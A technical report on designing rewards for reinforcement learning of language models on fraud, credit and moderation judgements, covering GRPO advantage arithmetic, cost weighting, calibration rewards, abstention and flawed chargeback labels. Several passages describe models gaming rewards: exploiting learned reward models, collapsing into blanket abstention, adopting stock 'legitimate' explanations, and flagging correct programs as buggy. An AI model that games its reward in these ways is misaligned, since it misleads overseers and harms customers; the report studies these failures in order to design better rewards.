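# Designing rewards for reinforcement learning on fraud and risk judgements

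## How reinforcement learning trains a language model to judge fraud and risk

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model by scoring each answer with a program and making high-scoring answers more likely. Developers first used it widely for mathematics and programming, where a program can check whether an answer is right. Researchers have since tried it on judgements such as whether an order is fraudulent, whether a borrower will repay, or whether a post breaks a platform's rules. For these judgements, the program can only compare the answer with a recorded label, which may be wrong, late or missing. This report is about how to design rewards when labels have these problems.

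### From one order to one update

In *Reinforcement Learning of Large Language Models for Interpretable Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on online shop orders from a Chinese payment company. Each record holds the delivery address, email and phone number, the device and its IP address, the card's type and issuing bank, and any earlier orders that share one of these identifiers. They prompted the models to give reasons first (signs of risk, signs of trust, and an overall assessment) and then a one-word verdict, in separate tags.

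One of their trained models assessed an order by listing risks and signs of trust before giving a verdict. The risks included an email address already attached to three cancelled orders, all for 48 dollars at one merchant on one card, and the use of a different card this time. The signs of trust included a valid delivery address and an IP address in the same town, Bay Shore, New York. The model concluded that the order resembled card testing, in which a thief tries stolen card numbers to see which ones still work, and gave the verdict "True", meaning risky.

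In each training step, the system gives the model an order and samples several complete answers, or rollouts. Because sampling involves chance, some rollouts may end in "fraudulent" and others in "legitimate". A program extracts each verdict and gives a reward if it matches the label from the bank that issued the card. The system then adjusts the model's weights to make the better-scoring rollouts more likely. Nobody has to write example explanations, which Lin and colleagues count as a main attraction because the alternative is to pay fraud experts to write up thousands of cases by hand.

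The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for training open language models. Until then, the usual practice was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which scores answers with a reward model, a second network trained on people's preferences. *Tulu 3* replaced the reward model with a verification function that gives 10 points for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. It applied this function to about 30,000 prompts, made up of school and competition mathematics problems and instructions where a program can check whether the answer complies. Adding the reward model's scores to the verification rewards made the results noisier.

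Two months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which made the approach famous. Training with only rule-based rewards raised a base model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models in that training because it had seen models exploit them, earning higher rewards without doing the task better (reward hacking).

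Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) suited mathematics and code because a fixed procedure can check whether an answer is right as often as training requires. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) restricts the term to tasks with such a procedure, like a compiler, an equation solver or a theorem prover. Most fraud detection work described as RLVR would not meet that definition.

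### The GRPO advantage, worked through

A reward of 1 means little by itself. On an easy order every rollout may earn it; on a hard one, perhaps one in eight. The update therefore needs a baseline. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict the expected reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops that network and compares the rollouts for one prompt with each other. For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

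$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the bank's label is "fraudulent" and the group has eight rollouts. Three end in "fraudulent" and earn 1, and five end in "legitimate" and earn 0. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also used groups of eight, in mathematics, while *DeepSeek-R1* used 16 and *DeepSeekMath* used 64.

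- The mean reward is 3/8 = 0.375.
- The standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.375 \times 0.625}$ = 0.484.
- Each of the three correct rollouts gets (1 − 0.375)/0.484 = +1.29.
- Each of the five incorrect rollouts gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484 = −0.77.

The update reinforces a correct verdict more strongly when fewer rollouts in the group are correct. If only one rollout in eight had been correct, its advantage would have been +2.65.

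The update then raises the probability of the words in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for the others. Clipping limits how much one update can change the model, and some versions add a KL penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. Lin and colleagues used a closely related method, Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), which clips whole answers rather than single tokens but computes the advantage in the same way.

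With an outcome reward, which depends only on the final answer, every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, including those in the explanation. If one of the three "fraudulent" rollouts invents a mismatch between two addresses, the invented sentence gets +1.29, the same as the true sentences around it. A rollout that weighs the real evidence carefully but reaches the other verdict gets −0.77 on every token. These errors can average out over thousands of orders, but only if sound reasons lead to the recorded verdict more often than unsound ones do.

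If all eight rollouts earn the same reward, the numerator and the standard deviation are both zero, so the formula is undefined. With rewards of 0 or 1, this happens exactly when the whole group is right or the whole group is wrong. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) follows the usual convention and sets the advantage to zero. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward then contributes no gradient, so only the KL penalty, if there is one, still updates the model.

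He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, found this problem in 28–45% of training batches in mathematics, across models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Training runs where it was more frequent early on tended to end with lower accuracy. Across 245 configurations, its early frequency explained about 62% of the variance in final accuracy. One common remedy, which *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) adopts, is to keep only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer.

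The model learns only from orders on which its own verdicts disagree, so if all eight rollouts approve an order that the bank recorded as fraudulent, it learns nothing from the mistake.

### Checking an answer and matching a label

"Verifiable" covers several quite different kinds of check. A proof checker accepts a formal proof only if every step follows, so an accepted proof establishes the claim, provided the formal statement captures what its author meant. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) trains a model against a toolchain of this kind. A unit test is a weaker check. It runs code on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones, which gives direct evidence of how the code behaves on those inputs but does not guarantee how it behaves on others.

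A fraud label is an entry that somebody made in a record. The reward program checks only whether the word the model gives as its verdict matches that entry, not whether the verdict is true. If the entry is wrong, the program rewards the wrong verdict every time. In the worked example, changing the label from "fraudulent" to "legitimate" reverses the sign of every advantage, so the five rollouts that answered "legitimate" get +0.77 and the three that answered "fraudulent" get −1.29.

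Rewards for mathematics and for fraud judgements both compare the model's answer with a label, and the code is almost the same. For school mathematics problems, *Tulu 3* extracts the final number from the answer and compares it with a key. Answer keys contain mistakes, as fraud labels do, but anyone who doubts a key can work the problem again, because the question contains everything that determines the answer. An order record, however, does not show whether the cardholder agreed to the payment, and examining addresses and devices cannot establish this for certain.

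Other fields have broadened the meaning of "verifiable" in the same way. *Minerva* (2026) trains models for cyber threat intelligence with a "verifiable" reward that checks answers against recorded identifiers, gives partial credit for hierarchical labels, and scores overlap when the right answer is a set.

### Why nothing checks the steps

The alternative to an outcome reward is a process reward, which scores the steps of the reasoning as well as the outcome. In mathematics, *DeepSeekMath* compared the two under GRPO and got better results from scoring steps, and *GRPO-VPS* (2026) reports higher accuracy and shorter reasoning than outcome-only GRPO. But step scores can be unreliable even in mathematics. *DeepSeekMath* reports that about 20% of the annotations in PRM800K, a collection of step-by-step judgements by trained annotators, are incorrect.

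A more basic difficulty with risk judgements is that no program can fully check them. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, a study from Meta, point out that compilers give definite feedback on code and symbolic tools can often check steps in mathematics, but moderation has no "safety compiler". In the Bay Shore explanation, a program could check the record to confirm that three earlier orders were cancelled. That a new card suggests a new attempt at fraud is an inference, and an honest customer whose card has failed will also try another one. No rule determines how heavily to weigh the cancelled orders against the matching location.

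Lin and colleagues left out process rewards because they had bank labels but no reliable signal for the intermediate steps. They also worried that a model would learn to collect partial credit for those steps. *SHE* (2025) is a partial counter-example from e-commerce search. It breaks the judgement of whether a product is relevant to a query into intermediate steps, which it describes as verifiable. A similar approach seems feasible for the parts of a fraud explanation that cite the record, but it would not check how the model weighs the evidence.

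Another reason the missing check on reasoning does more harm here than in mathematics is that a verdict can easily be right by chance. A muddled derivation seldom produces the right number, so a correct answer in mathematics is decent evidence for the steps that led to it. A verdict on an order has only two possible values, so if half the training cases are fraudulent, random guessing earns the reward half the time, whatever reasons the model gives.

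### Counting right and wrong verdicts

Rewards score one case at a time, but researchers judge the trained model by counting its verdicts over many cases. An invented example has 100 orders, 10 of them labelled fraudulent.

| | Label: fraudulent | Label: legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the order | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Model passes the order | 4 | 84 | 88 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

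The base rate is the share of fraudulent cases in the data, here 10%. Precision is the share of flagged orders that are fraudulent: 6 of 12, or 50%. Recall is the share of fraudulent orders that the model flags: 6 of 10, or 60%. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate orders that it flags, 6 of 90, or 6.7%. F1 combines precision and recall in their harmonic mean,

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 + 0.6} \approx 0.55$$

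and it is high only when both are high. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that match the label, is 90%. A model that flagged nothing would score 90% as well, which is why studies of fraud seldom stop at accuracy.

Precision depends heavily on the base rate. If recall and the false positive rate stay the same but half the orders are fraudulent, precision rises from 50% to 90% even though the model has not improved. This matters because training and test sets often have different base rates. Lin and colleagues trained on data with 47.2% fraud, so that a model could not earn most of the reward by passing everything, and tested on data with 9.6%. They chose F1 as their main target because they assumed that false alarms and missed fraud cost about the same. All these figures measure agreement with the labels, so errors in the labels also distort the figures.

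### The parts of a reward

Most systems add several rewards together. The model receives an accuracy reward when its verdict matches the recorded label, and a format reward when its output has the required structure, such as reasons and verdict in separate tags. Designers use a length reward, which depends on the length of the answer, to keep explanations from becoming too short or too long. For a rubric reward, a judge (usually another language model) scores the answer against a list of written criteria. The model receives a faithfulness reward when its stated reasons agree with the facts of the case. Liu and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean following instructions, and call agreement with the facts in the policy text "factuality".

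Designers disagree about how to weight the accuracy and format rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* gave them equal weight. Lin and colleagues weighted accuracy 2.5 times as heavily as format, because their models earned the format reward so consistently that it carried little information. *Reasoning Curriculum* dropped the format reward on the grounds that it can hinder exploration.

The advantage formula limits the effect of such weights. If all eight rollouts have the right format, they all get the same format reward, which the algorithm removes when it subtracts the mean. Dividing by the standard deviation then cancels the factor of 2.5, so the advantages are again +1.29 and −0.77. The weight has an effect only in groups where some rollouts break the format.

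The same division can also give a tiny reward a large effect. If eight rollouts all have the right verdict and format, and one earns an extra 0.01 for length, that rollout's advantage is about +2.65, the same as that of the only correct verdict in a group of eight.

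## Formal analysis: what a reward for correct verdicts encourages

This section assumes that every order is correctly labelled as fraudulent or legitimate. Real labels contain errors, but the assumption separates problems with the reward from problems with the records. Even with correct labels, an accuracy reward has several problems. Results without a named source are derivations that use invented numbers, not experimental findings.

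### Rare fraud

If 10 of 1,000 orders are fraudulent, a model that always answers "legitimate" is right 990 times and earns 99.0% of the possible reward. A detector that catches 8 of the 10 frauds and raises 30 false alarms is right on 8 + 960 = 968 orders and earns 96.8%. The accuracy reward therefore favours the model that catches no fraud.

Each caught fraud adds one correct verdict to the total from always answering "legitimate", and each false alarm removes one. Flagging orders therefore raises the total reward only if precision, the share of flagged orders that are fraudulent, is above 50%. The detector's precision is 8/38, or 21%.

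Group sampling makes it hard to recover from this. If the model answers "fraudulent" in only 1% of its rollouts on a fraudulent order, a group of eight contains at least one such answer 7.7% of the time (1 − 0.99⁸). Otherwise the group is unanimous and produces no update. A batch of 64 orders contains 0.64 frauds on average, so the model learns from a fraudulent order in roughly one batch in twenty. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) measured a similar shortage in training with groups of eight, where the hardest prompts produced an update on 2.14 steps per run, compared with 5.26 for easy prompts.

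### Unequal costs

Say that a missed fraud costs a payment company $c_{FN}$ and a false alarm, which turns away an honest customer, costs it $c_{FP}$. For an order with fraud probability $q$, approving costs $q\,c_{FN}$ on average and blocking costs $(1-q)\,c_{FP}$. Blocking is cheaper when

$$q > \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP} + c_{FN}}$$

If a missed fraud costs 200 dollars and a false alarm costs 20, the company should block any order whose chance of fraud is above 20/220, or 9.1%. For an order with a 15% chance of fraud, approving costs 30 dollars on average and blocking costs 17, so the company should block it. The accuracy reward favours the opposite verdict, because "legitimate" earns 0.85 on average for this order and "fraudulent" earns 0.15. That reward sets the cut-off at 50%, which is right only when the two errors cost the same.

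At these prices, approving all 1,000 orders costs 2,000 dollars. The detector misses two frauds and raises 30 false alarms, which cost 1,000 dollars in total, so it halves the loss but earns less reward. The cut-off also depends on the size of the order. It drops to 1% if a missed fraud would cost 2,000 dollars and rises to 33% if it would cost 40 dollars.

The obvious remedy is to weight the reward by cost, as eBay has done. With the costs above, a designer could give a reward of 10 for correctly judging a fraudulent order and 1 for correctly judging a legitimate one. Answering "fraudulent" then has an expected reward of $10q$ and answering "legitimate" has one of $1-q$, so the cut-off is 1/11, the 9.1% that the company wants. However, standard GRPO does not maximise this expected reward.

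### Why GRPO cancels the cost weight

All the rollouts in a GRPO group assess the same order, so they share one label. If the order is fraudulent, each rollout receives a reward of either 10 or 0. The factor of 10 scales both the deviations from the mean and the standard deviation, so it cancels when the algorithm divides one by the other. With three correct rollouts out of eight, the advantages are +1.29 and −0.77 whether the reward for catching a fraud is 1, 10 or 1,000. Penalties for wrong verdicts cancel in the same way.

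He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, derive the general formula. In a group with only two reward values, where a share $\rho$ of the rollouts gets the higher one, the advantages are

$$A_{\text{high}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}, \qquad A_{\text{low}} = -\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}}$$

and the reward values themselves appear in neither expression.

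This matters for orders that the model cannot tell apart. Let $q$ be the share of them that are fraudulent, and let $p$ be the probability that the model answers "fraudulent" on any of them. The logit, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, is a convenient measure of how far the model leans towards that answer. A small increase in the logit raises the log-probability of "fraudulent" by $1-p$ times that increase and lowers the log-probability of "legitimate" by $p$ times it. In a large group whose label is "fraudulent", a share $p$ of the rollouts is correct, and the average push on the logit is

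$$p\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}\,(1-p) \;+\; (1-p)\left(-\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}\right)(-p) \;=\; \sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

When the label is "legitimate", the push has the same size and the opposite sign. Averaged over all the orders, it is

$$(2q-1)\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

The square root is never negative, so the sign of $2q-1$ determines the direction of the update. If fewer than half of these orders are fraudulent, training moves the model towards "legitimate" on all of them, regardless of the costs. Smaller groups change the size of the update but not its direction, because the two labels still give exactly opposite updates for any given split of verdicts.

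*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) gives a different reason to drop the division, which is that it weights questions according to how much their sampled answers vary. The paper introduced Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the mean but does not divide. With a reward of $w$ for a correct verdict on fraud and 1 for a correct verdict on a legitimate order, the push becomes $p(1-p)\,[wq-(1-q)]$. This is positive when $q > 1/(1+w)$, so the cost cut-off returns. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) proves more generally that, without the division, a group's expected push towards a verdict is proportional to the difference between the two verdicts' expected rewards.

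The table compares the options for orders that the model cannot tell apart, with $q$ as the fraud share before any resampling.

| Training method | Push towards "fraudulent", up to a constant | Cut-off when $w = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO, accuracy reward | $(2q-1)\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | 50% |
| Standard GRPO, reward of $w$ on fraud cases | $(2q-1)\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | 50% |
| No division, reward of $w$ on fraud cases | $[wq-(1-q)]\,p(1-p)$ | 9.1% |
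| Standard GRPO, fraud cases sampled $w$ times as often | $[wq-(1-q)]\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | 9.1% |
| Standard GRPO, advantage multiplied by $w$ on fraud cases | $[wq-(1-q)]\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | 9.1% |

When the model answers "fraudulent" only 5% of the time, the push on a fraudulent order is 44% of its maximum with division by the group's standard deviation and 19% without it. Standard GRPO therefore gives a stronger push on frauds that the model rarely flags. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) prove that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the group's standard deviation is exactly the size of the training update. GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO does not, and DAPO discards the groups where it is zero.

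*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, warns that dividing by a small standard deviation on very easy or very hard prompts can also make gradients unstable. Both versions are biased, with or without the division. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that using only groups with mixed outcomes introduces a bias, which the division rescales but does not remove.

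Resampling is probably the simplest remedy, because it changes how many groups carry each label without changing the reward. Sampling orders in proportion to the money at stake would also account for differences in order size. But resampling also sets a cut-off, even if unintended. Lin and colleagues trained on data with 47.2% fraud and tested on data with 9.6%. If the two sets differ only in the mix of fraudulent and legitimate orders, training on the first multiplies the odds of fraud by 8.4. The model would then learn to answer "fraudulent" for orders whose fraud probability in the test data is above 10.6%. That cut-off suits a company for which a missed fraud costs 8.4 times as much as a false alarm, but Lin and colleagues took the two to cost about the same.

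### Rewards that every rollout earns

If every rollout in a group earns the format reward, subtracting the group's mean reward removes it from the advantage. Dividing by the group's standard deviation then cancels the weight on the accuracy reward. Without that division, the weight scales the size of the update.

The weights start to matter when a rollout breaks the format. Suppose three of eight rollouts have the correct verdict, and one of those three breaks the format but the program can still read its verdict. With equal weights, that rollout earns 1 for its verdict only, and the five wrong rollouts each earn 1 for format only. All six get the same advantage, −0.58, so the update discourages a correct verdict in the wrong format as much as a wrong verdict in the right format. If accuracy counts 2.5 times as much as format, as in Lin and colleagues' reward, the correct but malformed rollout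 gets an advantage of +0.63 and the wrong ones get −0.75.

Adding a second reward component restores only a little of the cost weight's effect, even though the group then has more than two reward values. Suppose that the model answers "fraudulent" half the time, and that half the rollouts earn an extra reward of 1 for something unrelated to the verdict, such as length. In large groups, a weight of 10 on fraud cases then makes the push from a fraudulent order only 1.4 times as strong as the push from a legitimate one, instead of 10 times. The cut-off falls from 50% to about 42%, still far from 9.1%. The extra weight mostly reduces the influence of the length reward on fraudulent orders.

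### Paying for calibrated confidence

If the model states a probability along with its verdict, the company can apply its own cut-off and change it when prices change. This works only if the stated probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 10% of the orders given a 10% chance of fraud are fraudulent. An accuracy reward doesn't encourage calibration, because a correct verdict earns the same reward whatever probability the model states.

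Proper scoring rules fill this gap. A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a score, and it is proper if the expected score is best when the stated probability equals the true one. The best-known example is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower scores are better.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty from the accuracy reward. If $V$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\hat{s}$ is the model's stated confidence in its answer, the reward is

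$$R = V - (\hat{s} - V)^2$$

They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If the answer's true chance of being correct is $s$, the expected reward works out as

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = s^2 - (\hat{s} - s)^2$$

The second term is zero when the stated confidence is accurate, and the first is largest for the answer most likely to be right.

For an order with a 10% fraud probability, the expected rewards are:

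- "legitimate" with 90% confidence: 0.81
- "legitimate" with 100% confidence: 0.80
- "legitimate" with 50% confidence: 0.65
- "fraudulent" with 10% confidence: 0.01
- "fraudulent" with 90% confidence: −0.63

The best response is "legitimate" with 90% confidence. The verdict is still the majority answer, but the company now also has the fraud probability it needs to make a decision. At a 10% fraud probability, approving the order costs 20 dollars on average and blocking it costs 18, so the company should block it despite the verdict. If the model had claimed to be certain, the company would have approved it. However, the incentive to report 90% is tiny, because claiming certainty lowers the expected reward by only 0.01.

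The same holds for rare fraud. On the 1,000 orders, answering "legitimate" with 99% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.9801 per order. A model that picks out the detector's 38 suspicious orders, and answers "legitimate" with 79% confidence on those and 99.8% on the rest, scores 0.9817. Unlike the accuracy reward, the scoring rule rewards telling orders apart, but only by 0.0016 per order.

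Some proper scoring rules do not combine safely with an accuracy reward. Damani and colleagues show that the logarithmic score, whose penalty has no limit, can make an answer that is certain to be wrong earn more than one that might be right. This cannot happen with exactly two verdicts, because their chances of being right add up to 1 and the likelier verdict always earns more. It can happen if the model has a third option, such as giving an unusable verdict. If the likelier verdict on an order has a 60% chance of being right, giving it with 60% confidence earns −0.07 on average under the logarithmic rule, while an unusable verdict with zero confidence earns 0. Under the Brier rule, the 60% verdict earns 0.36 and the unusable one still earns 0, so the reward does not encourage unusable verdicts.

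Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model would often lack the information it needed. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers, and 0 is perfect.

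| | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other sets | Calibration error on six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Accuracy reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Accuracy reward plus a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one point. In mathematics it cut calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10, with accuracy of 72.7% against 72.9% for the accuracy-trained model. Prompting the accuracy-trained model to analyse its own uncertainty lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of RLCR's improvement came from the reward. The separate classifier did nearly as well on HotpotQA, and a company that already has a trained model might prefer it, although it means running a second large model.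 The calibration error of 0.21 on the six unfamiliar datasets is still large. None of these datasets has an outcome as rare as fraud, and the incentive is weakest when outcomes are that rare.

Damani and colleagues left out the division by the standard deviation, which is essential for risk judgements. Suppose that every rollout answers "legitimate" on orders with a 10% fraud probability, with stated confidences close to 90%. When the order is legitimate, slightly higher confidence gains a little reward. When it is fraudulent, the same increase loses nine times as much. Legitimate orders are nine times as common, so the two effects balance and the confidence stays at 90%. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the gain and the loss equally large, so the gains outweigh the losses because legitimate orders are more common. The stated confidence then climbs towards 100%, whatever its starting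 value.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found this in experiments. They rewarded models with the logarithmic score for predicting outcomes that were random given the prompt. In a simulation with 20 categories of question, standard GRPO pushed predictions to the highest available value when the true probability was above 50%, and to the lowest when it was below. The calibration error was 0.239 with the division and 0.002 without it. In a second test, Qwen3-4B predicted whether disabling a gene would have a strong effect in a cell, and the error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. In both tests, accuracy was nearly the same either way, so a team that tracks only accuracy would miss the problem. Liu and colleagues also saw scores cluster at the extremes in Meta's moderation models. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty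 Expression in LLMs* (2026) reports a smaller benefit from removing the division, an average gain of 0.06 in its score for how faithfully a model expresses its uncertainty.

### Referring a case to a person

Most companies can also send a doubtful order to a human reviewer. If a review costs 5 dollars and the reviewer is always right, then with the earlier error costs the company should approve orders with a fraud probability below 2.5%, block those above 75%, and refer the rest. An order with a 10% fraud probability costs on average 20 dollars to approve, 18 to block and 5 to refer.

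An accuracy reward never encourages referral. "Refer" matches no label and earns 0, while even a coin toss between the two verdicts earns 0.5. The usual remedy pays 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and $-\lambda$ for a wrong answer. If the best available answer is right with probability $s$, answering earns $s - \lambda(1-s)$ on average, so it pays more than abstaining when

$$s > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

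A common choice is $\lambda = 1$, which makes abstaining worthwhile when the model is less than 50% sure. This rule is sensible in mathematics but has no effect when there are only two possible verdicts, because the likelier one is always at least 50% likely to be right. Referring orders whose likelier verdict is less than 90% likely to be right requires $\lambda = 9$. This refers every order with a fraud probability between 10% and 90%, whereas the appropriate range given the costs is 2.5% to 75%, so the two kinds of wrong verdict need different penalties.

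Dividing by the standard deviation removes $\lambda$ as well. Consider a group in which some rollouts answer "legitimate" and the others refer the order. The rewards are 1 and 0 if the label is "legitimate", and $-\lambda$ and 0 if it is "fraudulent". Because there are only two values in either case, the division cancels the size of the penalty. Averaged over many such orders, the update favours the verdict whenever it is right more than half the time. This is true of the likelier verdict unless the two are equally likely, so standard GRPO teaches the model to stop referring, however large the penalty. $\lambda$ still affects the update only in groups that contain both verdicts and a referral. Bottman and Oblomkov cite a matching result from *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026): when few rollouts answer, the division replaces the designed penalty with an effective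 penalty of 1.

In question answering, He and colleagues found the same failure and a way around it. They wrote a target accuracy into each prompt and set the penalty to match. With standard GRPO, the model abstained equally often whatever the target, because most groups contained only one or two reward values. They then removed the division and scaled down the largest rewards, which would otherwise have dominated training. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, a 4-billion-parameter model went from abstaining on about 19% of questions to about 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still nine points below the highest target.

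Too large a penalty can make the model stop answering, which is worse than missing targets. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, without the division. Before training, the model was right on 70.1% of the problems it answered. They expected it to stop answering if the penalty $\lambda$ exceeded 2.34, the value at which $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ equals 0.701.

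| Penalty, relative to 2.34 | Runs | Share of problems on which the model abstained after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 2 | 1% and 3% |
| 0.8 times | 1 | 3% |
| 1.25 times | 1 | about 6% |
| Four times | 2 | 99% or more |

At four times the predicted threshold, the model abstained even on problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training. The rule for $s$ treats each case separately, but one set of weights handles all of them, so as the model learned to abstain on hard problems, it also began abstaining on easy ones. A fraud model trained with too high a penalty could likewise learn to refer every order.

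The run at 1.25 times the threshold kept answering because the model's accuracy passed the 75% that answering required within 40 steps, before abstaining had taken over. Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race, and they tested the explanation on a synthetic logic task with a control that rewarded answers at random, at the model's initial success rate. The control gave the same average reward at the start, but its reward did not rise as the model improved. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, all nine control runs collapsed into the answer with the guaranteed reward, while five of the nine runs with a real checker did not.

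Fraud judgements may be closer to the control, because practice can make a model better at mathematics but cannot add information to an order record. Once the model has learned what it can from the record, its success rate stops rising, and a penalty that started too high will stay too high. Bottman and Oblomkov recommend starting with generous rewards for attempting an answer and cutting them once the model's measured success rate is high enough for the stricter setting. On the logic task, three runs that started this way stayed at least 67% honest, by which they mean giving the correct but harder-to-prove verdict, while runs without the generous start fell to between 4% and 15% at the same setting.

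Their experiments on code also show a danger in large cost weights. They asked two models whether programs were correct, and rewarded the answer "buggy" only if the model gave an input that made the program fail. When the reward for proven bugs was too large, the models began to call correct programs buggy, although that answer never earned anything on a correct program. The share of correct programs that the models judged correct fell from 80% to 45% in one model and from 74% to 52% in the other. A large reward for catching fraud could similarly lead a model to flag legitimate orders. These are small models, and most settings had only one or two runs.

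### Same verdict, same reward

None of these rewards depends on the reasons a rollout gives, so two rollouts that call the same order fraudulent get the same advantage, even if one cites three cancelled orders and the other cites an unusually long email address. Rewarding a stated confidence as well changes this only if the two rollouts state different confidences.

An outcome reward can still favour one style of reasoning over another, through how often each style ends in the right verdict. Let the model choose between two styles, using the first with probability $\pi$ on every order. Without the division, the expected push towards the first style is

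$$\pi(1-\pi)\,(a_1 - a_2)$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the shares of correct verdicts that the two styles produce. If both are right equally often, nothing pushes the model towards the sounder one.

When fraud is rare, rewarding correct verdicts can favour the worse style. Suppose the first style is the detector's careful weighing of evidence, with 96.8% of verdicts correct, and the second is a stock paragraph that finds nothing unusual and ends in "legitimate", with 99.0% correct. The difference is −0.022, so training gradually replaces the careful reasoning with the stock paragraph, even though every label is right.

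Damani and colleagues found that a good score reveals little about the quality of the model's written analysis. Their model analysed its uncertainty before stating its confidence, and the reward scored the confidence but not the content of the analysis. In mathematics, calibration improved, but the analyses stayed generic and often mentioned no specific step of the solution. To improve the analyses, they first trained the model on 500 examples written by DeepSeek-R1. Calibration improved a little further, but accuracy on unfamiliar tasks fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

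## Evidence from records: how fraud and risk labels differ from the truth

The previous section assumed that every order had the right label. Real labels come from disputes, investigations, missed payments and moderators' decisions. A model trained to match them learns to predict the recorded event, which may differ from the fraud or risk that the company cares about.

### What each kind of label records

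A chargeback is a card payment that the bank reverses after the cardholder disputes it. According to *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020), staff usually label a payment as fraud because of a chargeback request. The survey notes that these labels can be wrong because some cardholders never notice a fraudulent charge, and others dispute a payment for a different reason, such as disappointing goods.

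Card companies use the terms "first-party fraud" and "friendly fraud" for disputes over payments that the customer authorised. Visa and Mastercard both include accidental disputes in their definitions. Estimates of how common first-party fraud is vary widely. Mastercard's *What is first-party fraud, and why is it so hard to tackle?* (2024), updated in June 2026, reports that merchants and card issuers attributed about one in five disputes to it in 2025. It adds that 48% of consumers have disputed at least one charge they later realised was legitimate, and that most disputes are still coded as fraud. Datos Insights' *When Customers Become Fraudsters* (2025) gives a similar figure, 21% of chargebacks, for one group of respondents.

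Chargebacks911's *2026 Chargeback Field Report* (2026) gives much higher estimates. Merchants in its survey attributed an average of 43.8% of their chargeback losses to friendly fraud. The report also cites Visa data that put friendly fraud at 75% of chargebacks, and its own data that put it at 86%. Chargebacks911 sells help with disputes, so it benefits if merchants think the problem is large. Even the lowest of these estimates would mean that a fifth of disputes are false, which is a lot of error for a training label. Unreported fraud is harder to measure because there is no dispute to count.

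Chargebacks also arrive late. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) measured the delay in a working detection system. Only 1% of defrauded cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day, though a large majority were blocked within a week to ten days. Merchants who depend on chargebacks wait nearly a month, according to the 2020 survey. *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (2018), a case study from Microsoft, explains that the cardholder has to notice the misuse and then file a dispute with the bank.

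The delay affects only fraud labels. Nobody confirms that an order was honest, so a company treats every order as legitimate until a dispute arrives, and recent frauds look like honest orders. If 60% of a group of orders are fraudulent and 30% of those frauds come to light within a day, only 18% of the group carries a fraud label a day later. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) notes more generally that delay makes performance estimates out of date, and also biases them if it is related to the label or to the model's decisions.

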